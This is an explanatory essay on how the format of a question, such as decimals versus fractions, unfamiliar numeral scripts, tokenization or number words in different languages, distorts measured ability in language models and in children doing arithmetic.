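# How the format of a question distorts measurements of AI capability

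## Test scores, numerals and tokens

Format sensitivity is how much a test score changes when only the form of the task changes: its notation, wording, layout, medium or type of answer. Psychologists have long studied it in people doing arithmetic, partly because languages differ in how they name numbers. AI researchers now see it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In both fields, a low score leaves it unclear whether the test-taker lacked the ability or only had trouble with the format.

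In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) gave five systems built on freely downloadable language models 1,000 short word problems twice, once with decimals, such as 0.75, and once with the equal fractions, such as 3/4. Mistral Small 4, from the French company Mistral, answered 96.7% correctly with decimals and 87.4% with fractions. It solved 119 problems only with decimals and 26 only with fractions. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B fell from 99.0% to 91.0%, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B did not fall (99.3% and 99.5%). None of these models is among the strongest of 2026.

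Mistral's model can evidently add volumes, since it does so when they are written as decimals. The nine points it loses on fractions are a measurement error if the test is meant to measure the addition of volumes, but a valid result if it is meant to cover fractions.

### Ability, performance and two kinds of error

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance, a distinction that goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence, or ability, as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

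Most of what we know about the abilities of language models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model's accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. Accuracy measures performance, but Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, complains that researchers often report it as if it were ability, for example by describing a good score on a mathematics benchmark as "mathematical reasoning". Such reports assume that the benchmark has construct validity, a term from psychology meaning that a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recounts that the idea developed around tests of things that nobody can check directly, such as personality.

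A confound is a factor other than the ability under study that could explain a difference in scores. Atta-Duncan's comparison of decimals with fractions inside one model has few confounds, because the model, the problem and the settings stay the same. The comparison between models is much weaker. GPT-OSS-20B wrote out some reasoning before it answered, while the other systems had that feature switched off, so the reasoning, rather than a better grasp of fractions, may explain why fractions did not affect its scores. Confounds are a bigger problem in research on people. Children who count in Mandarin and children who count in English use different number words, but they usually also differ in their schooling and their experience with numbers at home, as Göbel, Inglis and Bahnmueller (2025) point out in *The cognitive processing of numerical bases*.

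The format of a question can understate or overstate a model's ability. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the first problem with a study by Hu and Frank, who tested whether language models are sensitive to English grammar. They showed a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which was better. They also compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences, without asking it a question. Models often did better when tested by their probabilities, because the question also required them to judge sentences, which is a separate skill.

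A grading program can also distort scores. Atta-Duncan's accepted 0.75, 3/4 and the computer notation 8.23e3, but not the textbook form, 8.23 × 10³. It rejected correct answers from all five systems until Atta-Duncan converted them and ran the program again. Someone who saw only the first set of scores would have concluded that the systems' reasoning collapsed on large numbers.

A format can also let test-takers earn points without the ability being tested, even if they don't cheat. Someone who guesses at random among four options will get 25% on average. A child who cannot divide can tell whether 90 is a multiple of ten by looking at the last digit. A model that saw the test questions during training may repeat the answers from memory, in which case its score will drop if the questions change form.

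*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that one success does not establish a capacity and one failure does not prove its absence. Millière and Rathkopf think that AI researchers apply only the first half of this rule, freely discounting good scores but taking bad ones at face value. They have a point, but with enough ingenuity one can find an excuse for any failure. Their own example shows how hard it is to settle such a case. Webb and colleagues reported that language models solve letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" about as well as people or better. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw the scores drop, and concluded that the models have no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group answered that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models did badly without a tool. Researchers can test this explanation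 by giving the models a counting tool, which should bring the scores back up if the explanation is right.

Format distortions matter most when a score triggers a decision. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. A test format can hide that ability, so that a dangerous model scores below the threshold, or reward guessing, so that a harmless model scores above it.

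### What a notation shows and what it leaves to be worked out

Number notation shows the effect of format most clearly, because the number stays the same when the notation changes. *Number recognition* uses the word "number" only for what does not depend on format. A numeral is a written symbol for a number, such as 24. A number word is a word for a number, such as "twenty-four" or the German "vierundzwanzig" (literally "four-and-twenty"). Everyday numerals, which most of the literature calls Arabic, use place value, meaning that the quantity a symbol stands for depends on its position. For example, the 2 in 24 means twenty, while the 2 in 42 means two.

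In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr defined a representation as a formal system that makes certain information explicit, together with the rules for how it does so. Thirty-seven, for example, is 37 in Arabic numerals and 100101 in binary, the base-two notation of computers. The Arabic form shows three tens and seven units, while the binary form shows a thirty-two, a four and a one. It is easy to see that 1000 is a power of ten, but harder to see this from its binary form, 1111101000. Sixty-four is easier to recognize as a power of two in binary, where it is written 1000000. Both notations contain all the information, but they differ in how much of it the reader has to work out.

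Marr also separated what a device computes from the representation and procedure it uses, and both from the hardware. A cash register adds prices. The laws of addition hold in any notation, but the usual method of adding the rightmost digits and carrying works only on place-value numerals. Changing the notation may therefore require a different procedure for the same problem.

Multiplication shows how different. In Arabic numerals, 73 × 27 takes four small products and a sum:

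73 × 27 = (70 + 3) × (20 + 7) = 1,400 + 490 + 60 + 21 = 1,971

In Roman numerals the problem is LXXIII × XXVII. One way to solve it is to multiply LXXIII by each symbol of XXVII and add the results. The two X's each give DCCXXX, the V gives CCCLXV, and the two I's each give LXXIII. Together these contain two D's, seven C's, three L's, eleven X's, one V and six I's. Exchanging five I's for a V, two V's for an X, five X's for an L, and so on, reduces them to MDCCCCLXXI, which is 1,971 again. A patient child could do every step, but there are more steps than with Arabic numerals, and so more chances to make a mistake.

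Zhang and Norman (1993), in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, used this pair of problems to introduce the representational effect, their name for the fact that different representations of one abstract structure can cause different behaviour. Their fuller study, *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems* (1995), compares notations at four levels. The top level is the number of dimensions. Tally marks have one, the number of strokes, and get unmanageably long. Arabic numerals have two, the value of a digit and the power of ten it is multiplied by. The second level is the physical property that represents each dimension. In an Arabic numeral, a digit's shape represents its value and its position represents the power. The third level is the size of the base, and the bottom level is the shapes of the symbols, which mainly affect reading and writing.

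The second of these levels best explains why some notations are easier to calculate with. Zhang and Norman split the multiplication of two digits into five steps and asked whether the information for each step is on the page (external) or has to come from the head (internal). The steps for multiplying the 7 in 73 by the 2 in 27 are as follows.

| Step | Result | Source of the information in Arabic numerals |
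|---|---|---|
| Get the powers of ten | 1 and 1 | Page: position of the digits |
| Add the powers | 2 | Page |
| Get the digit values | 7 and 2 | Head: meaning of the shapes |
| Multiply the values | 14 | Head: times table |
| Attach the power | 14 × 10² = 1,400 | Page |

The ancient Greeks wrote numbers with letters, and a single letter stood for 300. Its shape doesn't separate the 3 from the hundred, so people had to do all five steps in their heads. This casts doubt on Marr's aside that awkward multiplication was a key reason the Romans failed to develop mathematics. By Zhang and Norman's count, Greek numerals gave no help on the page either, yet the Greeks developed mathematics successfully. A notation determines how hard a calculation is, but it doesn't limit what its users can discover, especially if they can calculate in another medium, such as a counting board.

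Even when the numerals are the same, people can compare two numbers differently depending on whether both are visible. In earlier experiments, people held one two-digit number in memory, compared it with another on a screen, and were found to compare the two as whole quantities. Zhang and Wang, in *The Integration of Internal and External Information in Numerical Tasks*, showed 32 students both numbers on the screen, and the students seemed to compare them digit by digit. They were slower to judge 36 to 39 as smaller than 65 than to judge 41 to 44 as smaller, although 36 to 39 are further from 65, apparently because the large unit digits interfered with the comparison.

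### What a language model does with a question

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into chunks, or tokens, from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each with an identification number. The model uses that number to look up a long list of values, and it receives those values as input instead of letters or digits. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) explains that one tokenizer may keep "dogs" whole while another cuts it into "dog" and "s". Some tokenizers cut 1337 into "133" and "7", and others cut it into four single digits. In the first case, the token "133" stands for 1,330. In other numerals the same token stands for 133 or 13,300, and the model has to work out which from the surrounding tokens.

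The model then passes the whole sequence through its layers once and produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so each output token gets one pass through a fixed number of layers. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that many problems with a long chain of dependent steps cannot be solved in a single pass. The model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate results before its answer, because each token it writes brings another pass, and later passes can use the earlier results. A tester who demands only the answer prevents the model from doing this.

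### Three ways a format can matter

The numerals in a question may be hard for a model to read. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) took 336 arithmetic problems and replaced the familiar digits with those of 20 other scripts. The accuracy of four large models from 2024 and 2025 fell by roughly 66 to 87% on average. A script like Devanagari has its own ten digits and the same place-value system, so only the shapes of the symbols change (Zhang and Norman's bottom level), and the calculation should be no harder. On a separate test, the same models converted numerals from these scripts into familiar digits with average accuracies between 77 and 92%. They could mostly read the numerals when that was their only task, but did much worse when they had to read, calculate and reply in the same script at once, under instructions to give only the answer. Telling them the name of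 the script did not help. A key matching each unfamiliar digit to a familiar one helped most, even though it contains no arithmetic. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the corresponding distinction in general terms, between mapping a numeral to its value and carrying out a procedure on the values.

A format can also make the calculation longer while leaving the input legible, as Roman numerals do. When Atta-Duncan restated the quantities in smaller units, such as 2 metres as 200 centimetres, but still asked for the answer in the original unit, Mistral Small 4's accuracy dropped from 98.0% to 69.9%. Of its roughly 300 wrong answers, 265 were off by an exact power of ten, which suggests that it did the main calculation correctly but failed to convert the units correctly. Longer calculations also strain memory, and experiments with Welsh speakers suggest that in people, long number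 words alone can do this. Often a format both makes the input harder to read and lengthens the calculation. In Reddy's study, the tokenizers broke some scripts into more tokens per digit than others, and accuracy was lower for those scripts.

The remaining possibility is that the format affected what the test-taker learned, long before the test. A child whose language calls 12 "ten-two" hears the tens whenever she counts, and may come to understand them differently from a child who learns "twelve". Developers usually fix a model's tokenizer before training starts, and a model that has seen "dogs" only as a single token gets no help with it from what it has learned about "dog". Rewriting the test question may then change little, and the low score is a fair measure of what the learner can do, even though a format caused it.

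## Children who count in different languages

The idea that children learn arithmetic more easily if their word for 12 means "ten-two" dates back at least to *Practical Education* (1798), in which Maria and Richard Lovell Edgeworth suggested that irregular number words hold English-speaking children back. Psychologists returned to the idea in the 1980s as a possible reason why East Asian pupils do so well in international comparisons of mathematics. They call the supposed benefit the Chinese number advantage, though it would apply to Japanese and Korean children too.

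In Chinese, 11 is "ten-one", 20 is "two-ten" and 59 is "five-ten-nine", so a child who knows the words for one to ten can work out the rest up to 99. Psychologists call such number words transparent because they show the base-ten structure. English number words obscure this structure because "eleven" and "twelve" contain no recognizable "ten", the words from "thirteen" to "nineteen" put the units first, and "ten" becomes "-teen" or "-ty", which are easy to confuse.

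There is good evidence that transparent number words help children learn to count, but weaker evidence that they help children understand tens and units. There is little reason to think the words explain why East Asian pupils are better at arithmetic.

### Counting past ten

In *Preschool origins of cross-national differences in mathematical competence* (1995), Miller, Smith and colleagues compared 99 Chinese and 98 American children aged three to six. The two groups counted equally well up to 10. The Chinese children did better between 10 and 20, most clearly above 12, and by age four or five they were about a year ahead with the higher numbers.

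The gap between Chinese and American children starts after ten, where the two languages diverge. From one to ten, both languages have ten unrelated words that a child has to memorize, so a gap there would have pointed to teaching or to practice at home. The children's mistakes also fit an explanation based on language. According to the National Research Council's *Adding It Up* (2001), which also draws on an earlier study by Miller and Stigler (1987), American preschoolers often count "twenty-eight, twenty-nine, twenty-ten, twenty-eleven", which Chinese children hardly ever do. Although the American children were behind in number words, they understood counting just as well. They skipped objects or counted them twice about as often as the Chinese children did, and they were equally good at counting out a given number of objects in a game.

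Practice could still explain part of the gap. If most children in both countries had already mastered the numbers up to ten, extra practice at home would make a difference only for higher numbers. The mistakes are harder to explain by practice, since a Chinese child could just as easily say "two-ten-ten" for 30.

French is a similar case. Its word for 82 means "four-twenty-two", and its word for 72 means "sixty-twelve". Göbel and colleagues describe a study of transcoding, which is turning a spoken number word into a numeral or the reverse. English-speaking children did better than French-speaking children, but only with numbers above 70. A general difference between the two countries' schools is unlikely to explain a gap that begins at 70.

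### Building 42 out of blocks

A child can recite numbers without understanding that 42 is four tens and two units. In *Comparisons of Children's Cognitive Representation of Number* (1994), the psychologist Irene Miura and colleagues tested this understanding in 20 to 25 first-graders from each of six countries. They asked the children to build numbers from small unit blocks and longer blocks worth ten units each. Chinese, Japanese and Korean children mostly built 42 from four tens and two units, while French, Swedish and American children mostly lined up 42 units.

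Each child then had a second try. The experimenter reminded the child that ten units equal one ten-block and asked for a different way to build the same number. *Turkish Children's Cognitive Representation of Number* (Olkun, Reçber and colleagues, 2011) reprints the results of both tries and adds results for 47 children from Turkey. The table shows how many of five numbers (11, 13, 28, 30 and 42) the average child built with as many ten-blocks as possible.

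| Country | First try | Both tries together | Children who built all five this way on one try or the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 4.83 | 5.00 | 100% |
| China | 4.04 | 4.80 | 84% |
| Japan | 3.75 | 4.35 | 67% |
| Sweden | 0.57 | 3.44 | 65% |
| France | 0.39 | 3.39 | 35% |
| Turkey | 1.00 | 2.66 | 32% |
| United States | 0.38 | 1.59 | 8% |

On the first try, the Swedish children seemed to barely understand tens. With a reminder and a second try, almost as many Swedish as Japanese children built all five numbers from tens and units. The Swedish children were ten months older on average, which may have helped, but the French children were slightly younger than the Japanese and also improved greatly. So the first try mostly measured which method a child preferred. The American children improved much less and got most of their second tries wrong. English, French and Swedish all have opaque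 words for 11 and 12, so something other than transparency must explain the difference between the American and Swedish children.

The task was meant to reveal how language shapes children's idea of number, but the results depended heavily on the instructions and format. Saxton and Towse (1998), in *Linguistic relativity*, gave a similar task to 93 English-speaking and 50 Japanese-speaking children aged six and seven. When the experimenters used ten-blocks in the practice trials, the difference between the two groups disappeared. Practice may suggest to children which blocks to use. In the Turkish study, for example, the children practised on 2 and 7, which can't be built with a ten-block, so some may have concluded that they were supposed to use units. In an earlier study, Towse and Saxton (1997), in *Linguistic influences on children's number concepts*, also changed how children built numbers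 by making the larger blocks more noticeable.

Some of the evidence for a better grasp of tens comes from other tasks. Education Week (1993) reported that in Miura's earlier study of five countries, the Asian children were also much better than the Americans at showing that they understood place value. Göbel and colleagues describe another experiment, in which children saw objects arranged in groups of ten and had to hand over a given number, such as 32. Korean-speaking children started taking three whole groups and two single objects at a younger age than English-speaking children, who mostly counted out 32 objects one by one.

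But transparent number words don't teach place value by themselves. *Teacher support for children's base-10 understanding in Japanese kindergarten* (Ong and Kawata, 2023) cites a finding that Chinese four-year-olds had no clear understanding of base ten, although they used such words every day. Turkish is a useful test because it is only partly transparent. The word for 11 is "on bir", or "ten one", but 20, 30 and 40 have their own names. Olkun's group expected Turkish children's results to fall about midway between those of the Asian and Western groups. On the first try, the Turkish children were just above the Western children and far below the Asian children, and over both tries they fell behind the French and Swedish children. They did use tens more often for 11 and 13 than for 28, 30 and 42, which fits the structure of Turkish number words, but the larger numbers are also harder to build.

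### When the schools change and the words do not

East Asian pupils hear different number words, but they also often spend more hours on mathematics, and their families may value it more. Comparing generations is one way to separate these influences, because Chinese number words have stayed the same while schools have changed.

In *Computational and reasoning abilities in arithmetic*, Geary, Hamson and colleagues (1997) tested 372 people in China and the United States: sixth-graders, twelfth-graders and adults aged 60 to 80. They adjusted the scores for differences in IQ and, among the older adults, in years of education. The Chinese pupils were far ahead. In simple subtraction, 98% of the Chinese sixth-graders beat the average American sixth-grader. The older Chinese and American adults did not differ significantly on four of the five tests, and the Americans did better on the fifth, which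 was adding several numbers.

Geary's group attributes the change to better schooling in China and worse schooling in the United States. The older Chinese adults had grown up with the same transparent number words as the pupils, so the words alone cannot have produced the pupils' large advantage. The words might still have helped the older group as small children, but a test at age 70 would not reveal this.

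### Two languages of instruction in Hong Kong

Some schools in Hong Kong teach mathematics in Chinese, and others teach the same curriculum in English. *Linguistic influence on mathematical development is specific rather than pervasive* (Mark and Dowker, 2015) compared 49 English-speaking children in Oxford, 43 children at an English-medium school in Hong Kong, and 47 at a Chinese-medium school there. The children at both Hong Kong schools spoke Cantonese at home. All the children took a British test of number skills, from which the researchers calculated an arithmetic score. The children also read pairs of two-digit numbers aloud and pointed to the larger number in each pair, and solved 36 visual puzzles as a test of nonverbal reasoning.

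| Group | Children | Arithmetic score | Errors in comparing numbers | Nonverbal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Younger (about 7)** | | | | |
| Oxford | 24 | 4.33 | 3.08 | 24.17 |
| Hong Kong, taught in English | 27 | 11.81 | 1.44 | 29.74 |
| Hong Kong, taught in Chinese | 22 | 11.95 | 0.27 | 29.95 |
| **Older (about 9)** | | | | |
| Oxford | 25 | 10.22 | 0.48 | 26.32 |
| Hong Kong, taught in English | 16 | 18.69 | 1.75 | 30.38 |
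| Hong Kong, taught in Chinese | 25 | 22.24 | 1.36 | 32.04 |

The younger children in Oxford and at the English-medium school in Hong Kong learned mathematics in English, but the two groups' arithmetic scores were more than seven points apart. The two Hong Kong schools taught in different languages, and their scores were almost the same. The language of the mathematics lessons therefore cannot explain why Hong Kong was so far ahead of Oxford.

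The children at the English-medium school spoke Cantonese at home, so they may have learned to count in Chinese before they started school, and may still have been counting in Chinese in their heads. If so, they could have had the full benefit of Chinese's transparent number words whatever language their teachers spoke. Mark and Dowker accept that they cannot rule this out. But the Oxford children also scored more than five points lower on the visual puzzles, which contain no number words, so the groups must have differed in some other way. Mark and Dowker adjusted for the puzzle scores statistically, but this cannot remove differences in teaching or motivation that the puzzles do not measure.

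The comparison between the two Hong Kong schools has fewer confounds. Among the younger children, those taught in Chinese made fewer errors in comparing two-digit numbers, a place-value task that transparent number words should help with. The older children showed no such difference, but those taught in Chinese did better in arithmetic. The paper's abstract oversimplifies these results by reporting no difference in place value or arithmetic.

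This evidence is too weak to credit the number words with the older children's lead. There were only 16 older children at the English-medium school, and with one school of each kind, a single good teacher could account for the difference. The children at the Chinese-medium school were also older, by about four months in the younger group and five months in the older group, and the reported analyses adjusted for grade but not for age within a grade. Parents may have chosen the schools for different reasons, although Hong Kong allocates more than half of its primary school places centrally. The children at the English-medium school also had to work in their second language.

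The best sign in this study that language matters comes from counting backward from 30. The children at the English-medium school did much better than those in Oxford on the number skills test, but the two groups counted backward about equally well, and the children who had learned to count in Chinese did better than both. Counting backward makes a child work out the previous number instead of reciting a familiar sequence, and a regular number system makes that easier. The groups were too small for the researchers to test the differences between pairs of schools.

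### Welsh, and a prediction that failed

Welsh has transparent number words too (12 is "one-ten-two"), so researchers can study their effect outside East Asia. About 20% of children in Wales attend Welsh-medium schools, which follow the same national curriculum as the English-medium ones. *English and Chinese Children's Performance on Numerical Tasks* (Dowker and Li, 2019) summarizes a 2008 comparison by Dowker, Bala and Lloyd. The children at Welsh-medium schools were better at reading and comparing two-digit numbers, but not at arithmetic overall. The younger children in Hong Kong showed much the same pattern. According to Mark and Dowker, the Welsh advantage held even for children whose first language was not Welsh, which makes it less likely that second-language teaching alone held back the English-medium pupils in Hong Kong.

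In their own study, Dowker and Li tested 35 seven-year-olds in Oxford and 40 in Hong Kong who learned mathematics in Chinese. The Hong Kong children were well ahead on the arithmetic test, with an average of 18.35 points against 14.17. The researchers also wanted to know whether the children thought about two-digit numbers differently, and used three kinds of comparison:

- easy pairs such as 73 and 43, in which the units don't get in the way
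- misleading pairs such as 51 and 47, in which the smaller number has the larger unit digit
- reversible pairs such as 85 and 58, which contain the same digits in opposite order.

If transparent number words give children a firmer grasp of tens, the units should distract the Hong Kong children less, and their lead should grow on the misleading and reversible pairs. This would be an interaction, in which the size of one difference depends on another factor, but Dowker and Li found none. Both groups got nearly everything right, so accuracy could hardly have shown an interaction, but response times could. The Oxford children took 3.4 seconds on easy pairs, 3.8 on misleading ones and 3.9 on reversible ones, while the Hong Kong children took 1.5, 1.7 and 1.7. The Oxford children took about 2.3 times as long on every kind of pair.

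The same thing happened when the children had to mark the position of a number on a line. Dowker and Li expected the Hong Kong children to have a larger lead on lines that went beyond 10, where Chinese number words become more regular than English ones. But the two groups were about equally accurate on all the lines, and the Hong Kong children were already faster on the line from 0 to 10. Unlike Miller's preschoolers, who differed only where their languages did, these children differed in speed on every line. This suggests that the Hong Kong children were faster at such tests in general, or thought they were supposed to hurry, as Dowker and Li propose. The study had no task without numbers that could settle the matter.

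Other studies with number lines conflict. Siegler and Mu (2008), in *Chinese Children Excel on Novel Mathematics Problems Even Before Elementary School*, found Chinese kindergartners as accurate as American children one to two years further on in school. Another team found no such lead over Scottish children, who did better on the short lines. British schools teach with number lines, so the Scottish children may have had more practice. Laski and Yu (2013) tried to separate language from schooling by including Chinese-American children, who did better than American children who spoke only English but not as well as children in China. Dowker and Li take this as a sign that both language and education matter. But Chinese-American families may also differ from other American families in how much they encourage mathematics, and Olkun's group cites a study that found such a difference.

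### What a gap between groups can show

In their 2025 review, Göbel and colleagues conclude that transparent number words are easier to learn, and link them to better understanding of place value in preschool and first grade. The results for addition are mixed, and the number-line studies they cite found no benefit. Göbel and colleagues think that language plays a part early on, because children already differ in place value and addition before schools teach them. This is a reasonable argument against schooling as the only cause, but children also learn at home, and Siegler and Mu note that Chinese parents give their children arithmetic problems more often than American parents do.

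A gap in overall mathematics scores is therefore poor evidence for an effect of number words, because teaching, practice and attitudes could all produce it. Group comparisons are more informative when the structure of the words predicts where a gap should and should not appear, as it did for counting and for French numbers above 70. Adjusting the scores for IQ or parental help is less convincing, since researchers can only adjust for what they have measured.

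Even a gap exactly where it was predicted does not show which feature of the number words is responsible. Chinese number words name the ten, follow one rule throughout and are short, and any of these might help. Dowker and Li suggest comparing Chinese with Welsh, whose number words are equally transparent but longer. That would help test the effect of length, but it would reintroduce the differences between Chinese and Welsh schools, much as comparing two language models with different tokenizers usually introduces differences in size and training data. Researchers have made more progress by varying the number words or the sums within each group of people, as in experiments with Czech and Basque speakers.

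## Experiments that isolate the effect of number words

A bilingual person can take the same test in both languages, which changes the number words but not the person's schooling, family or intelligence. Ellis and Hennelly (1980) measured the digit span of Welsh-English bilinguals, meaning the longest list of digits they could repeat in the right order, in each language. The Welsh digits took longer to say, and people remembered fewer of them.

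The usual explanation is silent rehearsal. People remember a telephone number by repeating it to themselves, and the first digits start to fade while they repeat the rest. If each word takes longer to say, they can repeat fewer digits before the first ones fade.

Some intelligence tests include digit span. On the Welsh Children's Intelligence Scale, the digit span norms, or typical scores for each age, were lower than those for American children on a similar test. Ellis and Hennelly attributed this to the longer Welsh number words, not to a difference in intelligence. Their experiments are good evidence that testing a bilingual person in Welsh lowers the score. They are weaker evidence that word length explains the whole difference in norms, because the norms come from different children in different countries.

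They also predicted that mental arithmetic would be harder in Welsh, since it requires people to keep numbers in mind. But Welsh number words are transparent as well as long, and the two features could have opposite effects. That might be one reason why pupils at Welsh-medium schools had no overall advantage in arithmetic.

### When people cannot rehearse

Researchers can test the rehearsal explanation by having people repeat an irrelevant word aloud while they memorize digits, which prevents them from rehearsing. If one language has an advantage only because people rehearse faster in it, the advantage should disappear. According to *The effect of inverting decades and units* (Hayek, Karni and Eviatar, 2024), bilinguals in the experiments of *Reading rates and digit span in bilinguals* (Pinto, 1991) still remembered more digits in their mother tongue when they could not rehearse. Pinto suggested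 that this was because they had practised the digits much more in that language.

*The Determinants of Bilingual Memory Capacity* (Chincotta, 1997) found further problems with the rehearsal explanation. The time bilinguals took to say words did not predict how many spoken digits or ordinary words they could remember, although it did predict their memory for made-up words. The language they were schooled in also affected their memory for numerals. People may reconstruct a half-forgotten word if they know it well, which would make rehearsal speed less important for familiar words than for made-up ones.

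Practice could explain why the Welsh bilinguals remembered more digits in English, even though most of them rated themselves as more proficient in Welsh. A person can speak Welsh better and still have more practice with English digits, for example from learning arithmetic in English. Whichever explanation is right, digit span depends partly on the language of the test, and a psychologist who ignores this will mistake a difference in words or practice for a difference in memory.

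### Writing down what one hears

In German, 25 is "five-and-twenty", with the units before the tens. Psychologists call this inversion. It is awkward for children writing numbers from dictation, because the digit they hear first is the one they write last.

Czech speakers can say 25 with the tens first, as "dvacet pět" (twenty-five), or with the units first, as "pětadvacet" (five-and-twenty). Pixner and colleagues (2011), in *One language, two number-word systems and many problems*, dictated numbers in both forms to the same seven-year-olds. When the units came first, about half of the children's errors were related to inversion, such as writing 52 for 25. When the tens came first, they made hardly any such errors. Differences in schools or culture cannot explain this, because the same children heard both forms.

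*Sixty-four or four-and-sixty?* reports an overall error rate of 49% with the inverted words and 37% with the tens-first words. If half of the errors with the inverted words involved inversion, those errors affected about 24% of the answers. But the error rate was only 12 points lower with the tens-first words, so the children apparently would have made a different error on some of those numbers. Discounting every inversion error would therefore overstate how well the children did with the easier words.

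The children may have been more familiar with one of the two forms, which could have affected the error rates. But German-speaking children, who grow up with only inverted number words, also commonly swap digits. *Language influences on numerical development* describes a study by Zuber and colleagues in which almost half of German-speaking first-graders' errors involved inversion, about the same share as in Czech.

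*Language Effects in Early Development of Number Writing and Reading* (Steiner, Finke and colleagues, 2021) repeated Zuber's analysis with 170 German-speaking children and added 264 English-speaking ones. The children wrote and read aloud the same 44 numbers in first and second grade. Inversion again accounted for a large share of the writing errors in German, but for very few in English. Other difficulties were common to both languages. For example, children did better with numbers like 109 than with numbers like 190. Inversion cannot explain this, because neither number has both tens and units to put in the wrong order.

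The irregular French words for numbers from 70 up lead to different errors. French-speaking Belgians use the simpler words "septante" for 70 and "nonante" for 90. *Writing Units or Decades First in Two Digit Numbers Dictation Tasks* describes a study in which children in France made significantly more errors than Belgian children. A child who writes 82 as 4202 has written each part of "quatre-vingt-deux" (literally "four-twenty-two") in turn, as 4, 20 and 2.

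The type of error is better evidence of the effect of number words than the number of errors. According to *Sixty-four or four-and-sixty?*, Japanese-speaking seven-year-olds made about a sixth as many errors in dictation as German-speaking ones, and about an eighth as many inversion errors, in which digits are swapped. But Moeller, Zuber and colleagues (2015), in *Intransparent German number words complicate transcoding*, found that German-speaking children also made more errors of other kinds in putting numerals together. They think the German words leave children with a poorer understanding of how large numbers are built. Better teaching in Japan could also explain why Japanese-speaking children made fewer errors of every kind, though it would not explain why German-speaking children were so prone to inversion errors.

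A child who writes 52 for "five-and-twenty" may still know how much 25 is. If the teacher dictates "five-and-twenty plus three" and the child answers 55, the child added correctly and only made a mistake in transcoding the number word into digits.

Norway tried to abolish inversion. In 1951 the government told schools and state offices to say 41 as "førti-en" (forty-one) instead of "en-og-førti" (one-and-forty). According to the University of Bergen's *QUANTA researchers publish theme issue in the world's oldest scientific journal*, one reason was that people sometimes got confused when they read out the new six-digit telephone numbers. The university's account mentions no measurement of whether the reform reduced such mistakes, and there seems to be none. A comparison of mistakes before and after 1951 would have been hard to interpret, because Norwegians went on using both orders for decades.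 Dictating numbers in both orders to the same Norwegians, as Pixner did in Czech, would have been a better test.

### Do number words affect the calculation itself?

A person answering a sum has to read or hear the numbers, calculate, and give the answer. Number words could slow the first or last step without affecting the calculation. Psychologists can test this by showing the sum in numerals and asking people to type the answer, so they don't have to hear or say any number words.

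Brysbaert (2018), in *Numbers and Language*, describes an experiment of this kind that he published with Fias and Noël in 1998. Dutch has inversion (25 is "five-and-twenty") and French does not. When people said their answers aloud, Dutch speakers were faster with 4 + 21 than with 21 + 4, and French speakers were faster with 21 + 4. This makes sense, because a Dutch speaker has to say the "five" first. When people typed their answers, both groups were faster with 21 + 4. Brysbaert's group concluded that the language difference came from saying the answer, not from a different way of adding.

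One difference remained when the sums appeared as written words and people typed the answers. French speakers were faster with "twenty + four" than with "four + twenty", while Dutch speakers were equally fast with both. This difference could come from reading the words, so it does not show that the calculation itself was different.

Brysbaert also discusses a 2010 study in which Colomé, Laka and Sebastián-Gallés reached the opposite conclusion. They tested speakers of Basque, whose number words are partly based on twenties. The Basque word for 35 means "twenty-and-ten-five", or 20 + 15. If number words affect addition, Basque speakers should find 20 + 15 easier than 25 + 10, although both equal 35, while speakers of Italian and Catalan, whose number words are based on tens, should not.

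In the first experiment, 21 Basque and 21 Italian students said their answers aloud. The Basque speakers were faster with sums like 20 + 15 than with sums like 25 + 10, but the Italians were not. In the second experiment, 24 Basque and 24 Catalan students typed their answers. They held down the space bar until they knew the answer, so the time spent finding the right keys did not count. The researchers also included sums like 15 + 20, because a Basque speaker could have answered 20 + 15 by reading it out. The table compares the average times in the second experiment with those for sums like 25 + 10.

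| Type of sum | Basque speakers | Catalan speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 + 15 | 62 ms faster | 38 ms slower |
| 15 + 20 | 65 ms slower | 211 ms slower |

Both groups were slower when the smaller number came first, as people usually are. But the Basque speakers slowed down much less, presumably because the sum still contained the two parts of their word for the answer. This result is stronger than the difference between the groups on sums like 20 + 15, which was significant in the analysis by sums but not quite significant in the analysis that treated each person's average as one observation. The Catalan speakers' 38-millisecond difference could easily be due to chance.

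People typed the same two digits for all three sums and did not have to read any number words, so neither the input nor the output can explain the Basque result. The number words must therefore have affected a step in between, although that step could be memory rather than calculation. Basque speakers in effect break 35 into 20 and 15 whenever they read it aloud. After years of doing so, they may remember that 20 + 15 is 35, much as other people remember that 7 × 8 is 56.

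In a third experiment, the same researchers tested whether language affects people's sense of how large numbers are. Basque and Catalan speakers picked the larger of two numerals. In Basque, 42 and 53 both start with the word for forty ("forty-two" and "forty-thirteen"), while 52 and 63 start with different words ("forty-twelve" and "sixty-three"). If Basque speakers turned the numerals into words, they should have been faster with 52 and 63, because they could have answered from the first word of each, but they were not faster. The language effect seems limited to certain sums, and the Basque speakers do not seem to have had a different sense of quantity.

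The 1998 and 2010 studies can both be right because they compared different features of number words. Dutch and French speakers both form 25 from twenty and five and differ only in which they say first, which matters when someone has to speak. Basque speakers form numbers from different parts, so they get practice with different sums. Whether number words affect calculation may therefore depend on which feature of the words differs. Brysbaert still lists the question as unsettled.

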